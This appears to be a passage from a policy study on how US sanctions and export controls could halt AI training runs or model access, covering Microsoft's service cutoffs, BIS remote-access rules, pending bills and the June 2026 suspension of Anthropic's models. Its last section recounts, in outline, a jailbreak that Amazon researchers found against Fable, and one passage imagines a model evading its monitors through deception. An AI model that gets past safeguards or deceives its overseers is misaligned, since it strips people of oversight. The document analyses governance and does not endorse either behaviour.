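- 6 April: The United States designated Alfa-Bank and ATB. OFAC's licence gave companies until 6 May to wind down.
- 14 April: Microsoft shut off ATB's systems.
- 21 April: A deal to sell ATB collapsed.
- 22 April: ATB applied for bankruptcy and an Amsterdam court declared it bankrupt the same day.
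- 3 May: The court ordered Microsoft to give the bankruptcy trustees access to ATB's data.
- 5 May: OFAC issued a new licence that allowed companies to wind down their dealings with ATB until 12 July.

Microsoft cut ATB off eight days after the designation and 22 days before the licence ran out. According to the Dutch technology news site Computable, the trustees argued that Microsoft could have used the whole month. They had a good point, because the licence covered any company in which Alfa-Bank owned at least half. But the licence allowed only dealings that were "ordinarily incident and necessary" to winding down. Microsoft would have had to judge whether running a bank's email met that test, and OFAC might have disagreed later. Microsoft had probably not yet resolved its own case with OFAC, which may help explain its caution.

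Other suppliers chose different dates under the same licence. DNB's *Feitenoverzicht inzake faillissement Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V* (2022), a letter from the Dutch central bank to the finance minister, reported that several software companies, mainly American, had announced they would end ATB's software licences on 6 May. GTR's *Solvent but bankrupt*, an article in a trade finance magazine, reported that Amazon, which stored some of ATB's data, gave notice that it would withdraw. Computable reported instead that Amazon had already shut the bank out. GTR's version seems more reliable because it draws on an interview with Job van Hooff, one of the trustees, and on the trustees' official report.

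The loss of its Microsoft systems was one of several causes of ATB's bankruptcy. Several large Dutch banks were refusing to carry out its payment orders, and Van Hooff told GTR that "quite a number of banks" had refused incoming payments from ATB. A technology supplier withdrew the service that connected ATB to SEPA, the European payments network. Employees were resigning or threatening to. The central bank concluded that ATB could no longer count on having the systems, staff and information it needed to repay its depositors, and that it could not find replacement suppliers in time.

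ATB had tried to separate itself from its Russian owners by calling itself an independent Dutch bank, condemning the war, and changing its management rules so that the sanctioned shareholders had no influence over its policy. The central bank approved of these changes, but they made no difference under a rule based on share ownership. If the United States designated the Chinese parent of a Dutch AI developer, the developer would also be subject to the freeze, even if it could show that its managers made every decision in Amsterdam.

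### The trustees' fight for the bank's data

The trustees needed ATB's records to find out what the bank owned, sell its loans and investigate why it had failed. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Faces Dutch Fines in Bankruptcy of Russia-Linked Bank* (2022) quoted van Hooff as saying that the emails, spreadsheets and board minutes were largely in Microsoft's environment. Under article 105b of the Dutch Bankruptcy Act, anyone who holds a bankrupt company's records in the course of business, including records stored in the cloud, must give them to the trustees on request.

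Microsoft refused, saying that no one could force it to take criminal and financial risks under the sanctions rules and that the trustees should first ask the American and European authorities for an exception. The trustees' lawyer said that would take at least six months. The trustees had also set up a separate foundation to hold the data, so that Microsoft would not be dealing with the designated bank. The central bank and the judge supervising the bankruptcy had no objection to the foundation, but Microsoft called it an obvious attempt to evade the sanctions.

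The Amsterdam judge sided with the trustees on 3 May, 11 days after the bankruptcy. VBK's *Het recht van de curator op ongehinderde toegang tot digitale administratie*, a commentary by a Dutch law firm, reports that the judge gave Microsoft 48 hours to provide full access and forbade it to delete anything. The penalty was €10 million for each day of delay and for each deletion, up to a total of €100 million. The order bound Microsoft Ireland Operations, the Dublin subsidiary. The judge complained that Microsoft had played hide-and-seek by not revealing which of its companies the trustees had to sue.

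The Amsterdam judge found it implausible that Microsoft would run any significant legal risk by giving records to court-appointed trustees. So, unlike the English judge in the Bankers Trust case, he did not have to choose between local law and American sanctions. Wessels describes the decision as weighing the creditors' interest in a quick settlement against a risk that was probably small. Wessels also has some doubts about the result, because deposit insurance already protected many account holders and trustees who break sanctions may face penalties themselves.

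The threat of fines worked quickly. On 5 May van Hooff said he and Microsoft were "almost there" and he did not expect a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Close to Deal on Amsterdam Trade Bank Files* (2022). A single day's fine would have been more than three times what Microsoft paid OFAC the following year for seven years of violations. In the VBK commentary, Daniël Schuilwerve suspects that Microsoft may have deliberately waited for a court order so it could justify itself to the sanctions authorities afterwards.

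Faced with the same problem, Amazon accepted the foundation and agreed to release 44 terabytes of data, and the trustees never sued it. That makes it harder to argue that sanctions law left Microsoft no choice.

OFAC eased its position on 5 May with *General License No. 32* (2022), which covered only ATB and gave companies about two more months to wind down. Britain had let an earlier licence expire on 23 April, which forced ATB's British employees to resign. In May it issued a replacement that let anyone take part in the insolvency proceedings and let ATB pay its staff and suppliers, according to the UK government's *Amsterdam Trade Bank N.V Publication Notice* (2022).

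ATB had already closed when the court restored access to its records, about three weeks after Microsoft had cut it off. An AI developer in the same position might eventually recover its checkpoints, but it could not count on the Dutch bankruptcy rule, Article 105b, which covers a company's records. A half-trained model looks more like an asset. A solvent developer could not use the article at all.

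### The ICC prosecutor's email account

Karim Khan was the chief prosecutor of the ICC, the court in The Hague that tries people for war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. On 6 February 2025, President Trump signed an IEEPA order that accused the court of illegitimate actions against the United States and Israel. The order named Khan, and OFAC added him to its sanctions list on 13 February. The order did not sanction the court itself, which was Microsoft's customer.

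On 15 May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost his email (Quell 2025, *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work*). Court staff said Microsoft had cancelled his address and he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss provider. His bank accounts in Britain were also blocked, although Britain had not sanctioned him. Quell did not say when Khan lost the email account, so it could have happened at any point in the three months after his designation.

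Microsoft did not comment for that article. The following week it confirmed to a Dutch website that a sanctioned official no longer had access to its services, but did not say whether this concerned only a private account, according to Techzine's *Dutch parliament highly critical of Microsoft’s ICC blockade*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, then denied that the company had ended or suspended its services to the court, according to heise online's *Microsoft denies mail blockade at the International Criminal Court*. The denial was narrower than it may have seemed, since Microsoft could have kept serving the court while cutting off one of its users. Techzine's *Microsoft denies having suspended any services to ICC* reported that Microsoft had stayed in contact with the court while Khan's account was being disconnected.

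On 10 February 2026, Microsoft vice-president Hugh Milward told the British Parliament's Business and Trade Committee that the court had decided to respond to the sanction by ending Khan's service. He compared the court to Parliament, whose own digital department decides which members have working email. The committee's transcript, *UK trade deal with the US, India and EU* (2026), also records Martin Wrigley, a member of Parliament, telling him that Microsoft had to follow the sanction and so Khan was cut off. "We did," Milward replied, before repeating that the court could switch its own users on and off.

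The two accounts are largely compatible. Administrators at an organisation that buys Microsoft's email service can disable any user's account, so the court may have closed Khan's account after discussing the sanctions with Microsoft. If Microsoft had told the court that it could not keep serving him, court staff might reasonably have seen the closure as Microsoft's doing. Neither side has published those discussions, so it is unclear how much choice the court had.

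Microsoft also tried to influence the sanctions. In an email to a Dutch senator, published as Microsoft's *Deskundigenbijeenkomst 26/5* (2025), one of its lobbyists wrote that the planned sanctions had once been much broader. The Dutch government had argued in Washington for narrower ones, and Microsoft had held similar talks there. The lobbyist said these efforts had allowed Microsoft to keep serving the court. A hyperscaler that learned of a planned suspension order might lobby in the same way.

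The Dutch government's response was much milder than France's in 1982. In *Beantwoording vragen van de leden Bontenbal, Krul en Boswijk (CDA)*, a reply to members of parliament, Veldkamp and van Marum (2025) condemned the sanctions but accepted that the United States had jurisdiction over American companies. The two ministers would neither confirm nor deny that Microsoft had cut off the account. They said the government was talking to Washington, and to companies in the Netherlands about not going further than the sanctions required, but they did not order anyone to restore the service.

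The United States later sanctioned four of the court's judges in June 2025, two more judges and two deputy prosecutors in August, and another two judges in December, bringing the total to 11 people including Khan. *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC* (2026), a Justice Info article, quotes the legal scholar Benjamin Thorne as saying that American technology companies have nonetheless kept working with the court. He thinks sanctions on the whole institution, which the Trump administration was reportedly considering in September 2025, would halt its work. The court has begun replacing Microsoft's office software with OpenDesk, an open-source alternative developed by a German state-owned company.

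Thorne's distinction between individual and institutional sanctions also applies to AI. If OFAC designated a developer's chief scientist, the cloud provider would have to stop serving that person. The 50 percent rule would not block the developer itself unless the scientist owned at least half of it, so other employees could continue the training run.

### Nayara Energy and a sanction from Brussels

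Nayara Energy runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13% of it. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025. The United States and India had not sanctioned it, and Rosneft's stake was just too small to trigger the American 50 percent rule.

Microsoft nevertheless suspended Nayara's services on 22 July, four days after the EU sanctioned the company. Employees lost access to Outlook email and Teams. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court and announced the case on 28 July. It said that Microsoft had acted without notice, that neither American nor Indian law required the suspension, and that Nayara was losing access to its own data despite having paid for its licences.

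Microsoft had restored the services by 30 July, and it said it was discussing with the EU how to keep them running. The case ended without a ruling on whether the suspension had been lawful, and Nayara stayed on the EU's sanctions list. Microsoft's reversal suggests that the sanctions had not clearly required it to cut off an Indian company's email, or that it found what it considered a lawful way to continue. The lawsuit and the publicity probably led Microsoft to try harder to find such a way.

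Microsoft had reason to take the EU's list seriously because EU sanctions bind companies incorporated in the EU, such as its Irish subsidiary, and cover business done at least partly there. European governments can therefore stop an American provider's service in a third country, as the US government can, though the US has more of this power because the largest providers are American.

### What the three cases have in common

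| | Amsterdam Trade Bank | ICC prosecutor | Nayara Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who imposed the sanctions | The United States, after Britain had sanctioned the parent | The United States | The European Union |
| Microsoft's customer | The sanctioned bank | The court, which was not under sanctions | The sanctioned company |
| What stopped | The bank's email and document systems | One person's email account | Employees' email and Teams |
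| Time from listing to loss of service | 8 days | Unknown, at most about three months | 4 days |
| Outcome | A court ordered access to the data after 19 days | Khan moved to a Swiss provider | Microsoft restored service after about 8 days |

No government is known to have ordered Microsoft to cut off any of these users. The sanctions made it illegal, or at least risky, to keep serving them from a date the governments set, and the company (or, in Khan's case, perhaps the court) decided how to respond. Microsoft also chose when to act, and it cut off ATB three weeks before it had to.

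The four-day and eight-day delays are poor guides to how fast a designation could stop a training run, because the timing depends so much on the provider and the only two known delays were both at Microsoft. Microsoft might have needed those days for legal review, or it might have chosen a convenient moment. A provider that had prepared for the designation could move much faster, and one that wanted to keep a valuable customer could take longer while its lawyers studied the licence.

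The cases also provide little evidence about what would happen to running machines. All three mainly involve email and documents, which are useless once people cannot log in. A training run can continue for hours or days with nobody logged in. If a provider only disabled the developers' accounts, as happened to Khan, the chips might keep computing. A designation would also require the provider to stop the machines, because renting them out is a service to the designated customer, but staff would have to do this separately. Amazon's service to ATB is the closest example to rented computing, but accounts conflict about whether anything was switched off.

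### Designation as an indirect way to stop a training run

These cases suggest that designating an AI developer could stop its training run, though not necessarily faster than ordering the provider to stop it. Designation has the advantage of binding every American provider at once, so the developer could not simply move its work from Microsoft to Amazon. It also freezes the checkpoints in the provider's possession. Officials would not need to know which machines the developer was using, or even which provider it rented from.

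A direct order would still probably stop the machines sooner. It could name the workload and set a deadline in hours, so the provider would not have to search for a match, investigate the owners or interpret a licence. The sanctions list is public, so a designated developer would learn of its designation at the same time as the provider. If the provider then took four days to act, the developer could use that time to copy its checkpoints to a company outside American control. On a cluster of 20,000 chips, it would also get 1.9 million more chip-hours of training.

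The government could reduce that delay by combining the two methods. Carter's aides telephoned bankers on the morning of the 1979 freeze, and OFAC could likewise warn a hyperscaler shortly before publishing a designation. It could also omit the usual wind-down licence, or write one that did not cover computing and the transfer of checkpoints. Otherwise, a month-long licence like the one OFAC gave for ATB might let the developer argue that retrieving its model was part of winding down. If officials telephoned the provider to tell it what to switch off and when, the thing making the shutdown fast would be their call, though the legal authority would still come from the designation.

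Designation is also a crude way to stop a single workload. ATB had been solvent, but it was bankrupt 16 days after the United States designated it. A designated AI developer would lose its bank accounts, software and American staff along with its chips. That might suit a government that wanted to destroy the company, but it would be excessive for one that wanted to pause a training run while it investigated. If the developer went bankrupt, a local court would appoint trustees, who would have their own legal duty to recover its assets, including the model.

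The greatest limitation is that OFAC can designate only targets that meet the criteria in an executive order, and that order must deal with a declared emergency. ATB qualified because it belonged to a bank that OFAC had designated under an existing order on Russia. In the imagined training run, the government could reach the Dutch subsidiary through its Chinese parent if the parent met the criteria of an existing order, such as those on hacking. But if the parent were a large technology company, designating it would also disrupt its dealings with American customers and suppliers worldwide.

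An ordinary European developer does not obviously meet the criteria of any existing sanctions order. The president would need to issue a new one, perhaps after declaring a new emergency, and could just as easily use the same powers to order the suspension directly. An American laboratory would be even harder to sanction. OFAC has occasionally frozen the property of American organisations, including the Holy Land Foundation, a Texas charity it designated in 2001 for funding Hamas, but it relied on their links to foreign targets. A laboratory whose only foreign connection was a rented cluster in Frankfurt would have a strong argument that it did not belong on a sanctions list.

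## Rules aimed at cloud services: Russia, foreign customers and remote access

The US government has also regulated cloud services directly, with rules that can apply to customers who are not on a sanctions list. It has banned some cloud services in Russia, proposed identity checks on foreign customers, and restricted data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. The data centre restriction took effect in November 2026. It comes closest to covering the imagined training run, but only if the customer has a parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

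### The 2024 ban on some cloud services to Russia

On 12 June 2024 OFAC banned the supply of certain computing services to anyone in Russia. It acted under Executive Order 14071, an IEEPA order that President Biden signed on 6 April 2022. The order let the Treasury ban "any category of services" to Russia, so OFAC could add cloud services with a two-page document, *Prohibition on Certain Information Technology and Software Services* (2024).

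The ban covers IT consultancy and design of every kind. It covers IT support and cloud-based services only for enterprise management software, which companies use for tasks such as tracking stock and customers, and for design and manufacturing software. OFAC said the G7 countries wanted to disrupt the Russian defence industry's reliance on Western IT. The ban would probably not apply to a Russian company that rented bare machines and trained an AI model with its own code. OFAC had used the same executive order in September 2022 to ban quantum computing services to Russia. That earlier ban is closer to a ban on chip rental, because companies usually sell time on a quantum computer by giving customers remote access to it.

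OFAC made several deliberate exceptions to the 2024 ban. Providers may still serve Russian companies that Americans own or control, and may help foreign owners close or sell their Russian businesses. They may also provide services for software that the Commerce Department has licensed for Russia, or would allow there if its rules applied. OFAC issued general licences the same day as the ban, including one for telecommunications and certain internet communications. A government that banned AI services might make a similar exception to avoid a dispute over IEEPA's exemption for informational materials.

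The ban applies to services supplied from the United States and to US persons wherever they are. It also covers indirect supply, so a hyperscaler's Irish subsidiary could not use its American parent's software and engineers to provide a banned service.

Providers had 92 days to prepare, until 12:01 a.m. on 12 September. The law firm Miller & Chevalier, in *OFAC Announces Prohibitions on Provision of Certain IT and Software Services* (2024), warned of possible "far-reaching consequences" for companies that deliver software through the cloud. But the largest providers had already been withdrawing from Russia for two years. In March 2022 Amazon and Google stopped accepting new Russian cloud customers, and Microsoft suspended new sales there. In March 2024 the Russian software distributor Softline told its clients that Microsoft would soon cut off many cloud products because of EU sanctions.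 This makes it hard to tell how many services stopped because of OFAC's deadline, or how quickly the companies could have acted without one.

None of the three imagined customers is in Russia, so the ban would not affect them. A president could copy its structure, though, with an order that let a department ban AI training services to a class of foreign customers and add to the class later. OFAC chose the 92-day delay, and a department could make a new ban take effect immediately. But the president would find it much harder to justify an emergency over Germany or the Netherlands than over Russia.

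### Identity checks and "special measures"

Executive Order 13984 is the order about foreign hackers that President Trump reported to Congress in January 2021. It relies on IEEPA and on the emergency President Obama declared in 2015 over cyberattacks. It concerns "infrastructure as a service", meaning rented processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. This includes a reservation of 20,000 AI chips.

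Besides requiring identity checks, the order provided for "special measures", which resemble a suspension order. The Secretary of Commerce could prohibit providers from opening or maintaining an account, or set conditions on it. A ban on maintaining an account would let the secretary end a job already under way. A special measure could apply to one foreign person with a pattern of using American cloud services for malicious cyber activity, or to everyone in a country where a significant number of people had done so.

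The department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024. Providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses and payment details, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. The proposal also included a reporting duty that Biden had requested in his October 2023 executive order on AI. Providers would have had 15 days to tell the department after learning that a foreign customer's transaction could result in training a large AI model with capabilities useful to hackers.

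These reports would have solved one of the government's practical problems, finding out that a training run exists. 20,000 chips can do a lot of computation in fifteen days, but a run that lasts for months would still be mostly unfinished at that point.

Little of this was in operation in late 2026. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, which removed the instruction behind the training reports. The Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final rule on identity checks. Executive Order 13984 still seems to be in force, but it forbids the secretary to require special measures until 180 days after the final identity rules, so the measures are unavailable if there are no final rules. A president could amend the order to remove the waiting period, but writing a new IEEPA order for the case at hand would be about as easy.

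Even with the rules in place, the special measures would be poorly suited to the three customers. They do not apply to an American laboratory. The European company and the Dutch subsidiary are foreign, but training a model is not in itself malicious cyber activity. The secretary would have to show a pattern of hacking, or restrict accounts throughout the Netherlands to reach one developer there.

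Some members of Congress have since proposed voluntary reporting. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act in the House on 26 June. The bill would let providers report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries to the Commerce Department. The reports might warn officials of misuse, but the bill would not give them any new power to stop it.

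### Why renting a chip was not an export

BIS long held that renting out time on a chip was not an export. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces this position to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that the EAR did not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud. The EAR govern goods, software and technology, whereas computing capacity is a service.

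BIS addressed a narrower question in 2011, advising that a provider did not need an export licence merely because its foreign technicians might see customers' controlled data. In 2014 it reaffirmed its general position. According to Wiley, BIS has likewise not treated letting foreigners use a program on an American server as an export if they could not download it and did not receive any code, licence key or controlled technology.

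These opinions left a large gap, because a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent one in another country. They also weakened any attempt to base a suspension order on export law, because BIS cannot stop a rental by refusing a licence if the rental doesn't require one. BIS's June 2026 letter to Anthropic is hard to reconcile with these opinions.

In May 2025 BIS issued guidance that partly worked around the opinions without withdrawing them. It relied on the "catch-all" controls in Part 744 of the EAR, under which someone may need a licence because of what they know about the intended use, even for an item that would otherwise need none. Baker McKenzie notes that training AI models for certain foreign parties could trigger these controls. The guidance concerned companies headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, BIS's list of countries under a US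 arms embargo, which includes China. A licence might be needed if the supplier knew the model would help make weapons of mass destruction or serve military intelligence.

The guidance covered supplying chips to a cloud company that would use them for such training, changing the use of chips the company already had, and "support" by US persons. That support can include performing a service, even if no American item is involved.

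The rule on support is the part of export law that best fits a job already running. An engineer in Seattle who kept the machines working for a Chinese military intelligence service would need a licence, whether or not BIS considered the rental an export. BIS can also notify a particular US person that certain support requires a licence. But the rule would not help against an ordinary commercial model, because it covers only a short list of military and weapons-related purposes. It also would not cover a German engineer working in Frankfurt, who is not a US person.

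### Conditions on chips in foreign data centres

BIS can also control later use of a chip by setting conditions when it licenses the export. A foreign data centre that wants American chips may have to accept limits on who can rent them. If the operator breaks the conditions, BIS can penalise it and refuse further shipments.

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) created a programme of this kind in October 2024. Approved data centres may receive advanced chips without a separate licence for each shipment. BIS can suspend or revoke the approval, so operators have a continuing reason to cooperate.

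In January 2026 BIS set conditions for some chip sales to China. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that exporters must give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in China, Russia or six other countries, or whose ultimate parent is. Exporters must also verify that there are customer checks and restrictions on remote access and on moving model weights. The same rule, published in the Federal Register, kept a presumption of denial for Chinese-owned companies outside China. The Dutch subsidiary would therefore have trouble importing chips, which gives it a reason to rent them.

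These conditions have little effect on a hyperscaler's European region. Exporters do not generally need a licence to send advanced chips to an American company's data centre in Western Europe, so the chips arrive without conditions. BIS has more influence in the Gulf states, where exporters do need a licence.

On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a company with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese ultimate parent, even if the company itself is elsewhere. The requirement dated from November 2023. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), "until further notice" the guidance did not require genuine data centre operators that were otherwise following the EAR to stop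 using or servicing chips already in operation.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Less than six months later, BIS went further with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). It took effect on 19 November as an interim final rule, which applies while the public is still commenting on it. In the press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, and that the aim was "further aligning" the protections on remote access with those on physical shipments.

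The rule regulates the supply of chips to the data centre and does not declare that renting out a chip is an export. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS will judge applications case by case. There is an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopping website shows its users.

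Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's peak speed with the precision of its arithmetic. An Nvidia H100 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. If the imagined run used 20,000 H100s, their combined score would be about 26 times the threshold. A provider could not avoid the rule by dividing the work between several sites, because BIS counts data centres that share resources as a single system.

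The rule also covers chips that are already abroad. If a data centre starts providing significant computing to a Chinese-owned customer after it receives the chips, the owner, the operator or another party making the transfer must get a licence. This requirement depends on American export law, which defines an "in-country transfer" as a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. A chip in Frankfurt can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack if someone new starts using it.

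The German subsidiary that runs the region would need the licence even though it is not a US person, because the requirement depends on the chip and not on who operates it. The rule also applies to data centres that no American company runs. European governments rejected the idea of tying legal duties to a product in this way during the pipeline dispute.

#### New and existing training runs

When a customer began renting matters considerably. If the Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese company asks for 20,000 chips in December 2026, the provider must get a licence before letting it use them. If BIS refuses, the run never starts.

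If the subsidiary was already training its model on 19 November, the provider has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. A provider that continues without one will "face future export restrictions". This threat is unusual because a company that acts without a required export licence has normally broken the law. BIS may have doubted that it could make the existing service illegal, because no new export or transfer occurs when the same customer keeps using the same chips. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements "contestable".

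The 90-day period would allow many training runs to finish. But the provider might struggle to run the cluster normally in the meantime, because a supplier that knows about the Chinese-owned customer would need a licence to send replacements for failed chips. A hyperscaler would also worry about losing access to new chips, which would cost it far more than losing one customer. For both reasons, a provider might end the service well before the deadline.

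The host government would also have to consider the rule, because BIS plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions or new licence requirements for chips. If the Netherlands ordered a provider to keep serving the Chinese-owned developer, it might put its own supply of AI chips at risk. France did not face a comparable threat in 1982, when it ordered Dresser France to deliver its compressors.

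The rule would not affect the European company or the American laboratory, however dangerous their models were, unless they were computing for a Chinese-owned client. BIS also used the rule to abolish the export category for AI model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the government had never enforced. An official who wanted the provider to withhold the Dutch subsidiary's checkpoints would therefore need another legal basis.

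### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the simpler solution of giving BIS express power over remote access. Representative Mike Lawler's Remote Access Security Act would add "remote access" to ECRA alongside exports, re-exports and in-country transfers. BIS could then require a licence for it and penalise companies that provided it without one. Baker McKenzie expects that BIS could take action against foreign companies as well as American ones.

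The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, with 39 members not voting, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee. In June Lawler proposed adding the same text to a larger bill, as shown in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). PolicySoup's *Remote Access Security Act* still lists the original bill as in committee, and neither chamber's version appears to have become law.

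Two Republicans and two Democrats introduced a separate Senate bill, S. 3519, in December 2025. It has the same name as the House bill but differs greatly in whom it would cover. The House text of the U.S. Congress's *Remote Access Security Act* defines remote access as use of an American-controlled item by any "foreign person" through a network, "from a location other than where the item is", and would include even negligent access.

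The U.S. Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025) adds several conditions. The user must be a "foreign person of concern", which covers the governments of certain adversary countries, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there, and people under those governments' jurisdiction. The user must also be outside the United States, away from the item, and renting it through a cloud infrastructure service. The Secretary of Commerce must determine that the use "has demonstrated a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy. The new power would expire after ten years.

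The table shows whom BIS could regulate under the November rule and each bill.

| Customer | November 2026 rule | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| US laboratory | No, unless it is computing for a Chinese-owned company | Generally no, though its foreign staff and subsidiaries might count | Generally no |
| European company | No, unless it is computing for a Chinese-owned company | Yes, if it uses the chips from another location | No |
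| Dutch subsidiary of a Chinese parent | Yes | Yes, if it uses the chips from another location | Yes, if the secretary finds a serious risk |

#### Chips in the customer's own country

Both bills leave it unclear whether customers who use chips in their own country are accessing them remotely. Suppose a German company's engineers in Munich train a model on chips in Frankfurt. This is remote access if "location" means a building or a city, but not if it means a country, since the engineers and the chips are both in Germany.

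The second reading fits the text better. Neither definition mentions crossing a border, and the Senate's drafters specified a location when they wanted one, requiring the user to be "outside the United States". American export law already applies to some transfers within a single foreign country. But the bill's supporters were mainly worried about Chinese companies that rent chips elsewhere, and a court might doubt that Congress meant to regulate a German company's use of computers in Germany. BIS could try to settle this by regulation, but after *Loper Bright*, judges would not have to defer to it.

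On either reading, a customer might avoid the definition by sending a few engineers to work inside the data centre. That would be awkward, but a developer with a training run worth protecting could do it, since a run needs few people once it has started. The November rule does not have this weakness because it depends on whom the computing is for, wherever they are.

#### A US customer using chips abroad

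An American laboratory is not a foreign person, so neither bill would ordinarily cover its use of chips in Frankfurt. The House text might cover it in two cases. If the laboratory rents the chips through a British or Irish subsidiary, that subsidiary is foreign. ECRA also treats individuals as foreign if they are neither US citizens nor permanent residents, apart from some protected groups such as refugees, so a Canadian researcher on a work visa in San Francisco might need permission to log in to the cluster.

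This resembles an existing rule, under which BIS treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee in the United States as an export. But the laboratory could leave the run to its American staff, in which case BIS would have slowed the work without stopping it.

The Senate bill lists training a model that evades human control through deception among the uses that might show a serious risk. That closely matches the case of researchers at an American laboratory discovering that their model is evading its monitors. But the bill would give BIS power over such a model only if the user was a foreign person of concern. The words "has demonstrated" could also cause difficulty early in a training run, when officials might have only a prediction of what the finished model would do.

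#### Using the Act to stop a run

Neither bill directly orders anyone to suspend service, but if the House version became law, BIS could presumably send a provider an is-informed letter saying that the provider needed a licence to keep giving a named customer remote access. The provider would then have to stop the service or break the law, even without a new emergency or a sanctions listing. The Senate bill would require the secretary to keep Congress informed of planned regulations, but not to get its approval for action against one customer.

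The House bill is also the only measure here that would clearly help the US government against an ordinary European company, which would make it the most objectionable one in Europe. The German government might accept that the United States can restrict a Chinese group's use of American chips, but not that a German company needs an American licence to use a computer in Frankfurt.

In the meantime, the House vote to add remote access to ECRA could weaken BIS's position. The vote implies that the existing law does not cover remote access, and a provider challenging the November rule could cite it. Courts usually give little weight to bills that have not become law, and BIS can reply that its rule controls chips and their end use, which ECRA already covers. That reply is fairly strong when a data centre takes on a new Chinese-owned customer, but weaker when BIS tries to end a rental that was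 lawful when it began.

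## The June 2026 letter that made Anthropic switch off two models

Five months before BIS issued its rule on remote access to chips, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict remote access to AI models. On 12 June 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the American developer Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreigner could use its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide that night, including the version of Fable that Amazon offered from a cloud region in Sweden.

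### The release, the letter and the shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable and Mythos, on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they were the same underlying system with different safeguards. Fable was for general use and had strong protections against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that used it for cyber defence under the Project Glasswing programme.

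Researchers at Amazon soon found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon rents computing to Anthropic and has invested at least $13 billion in it. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, described it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies had called senior officials by Friday morning, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

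Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the new model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat" that it did not specify. Anthropic left them running. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

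The government may have been better prepared than this suggests. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's release. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that officials had threatened Anthropic with such controls a couple of weeks earlier, after learning that a foreign organisation with Chinese ties could use Mythos. Anthropic was also in a court fight with the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

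Restoring the models took much longer than removing them. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found the company's first fixes inadequate, a US official said in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter that let organisations on an approved list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos. He could change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

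The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable to users worldwide the next day. According to Lutnick's letter, as quoted by 9to5Mac, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future releases, and report any "malicious activity" it found. Officials had therefore used the licence requirement to obtain promises about later models as well as a fix to the current one.

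### Two accounts of the jailbreak

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw Fable because it put a consumer product ahead of safety. An official quoted by Politico, as reproduced by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, called export controls "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Officials also told Axios that they did not consider other companies' models national security threats because none surpassed Mythos's level.

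Anthropic said the technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. In the statement it published that night, the company said it had received only verbal evidence, and that the flaws in a demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known. It later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report. Three less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws as Fable. In one example, Fable had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do that too.

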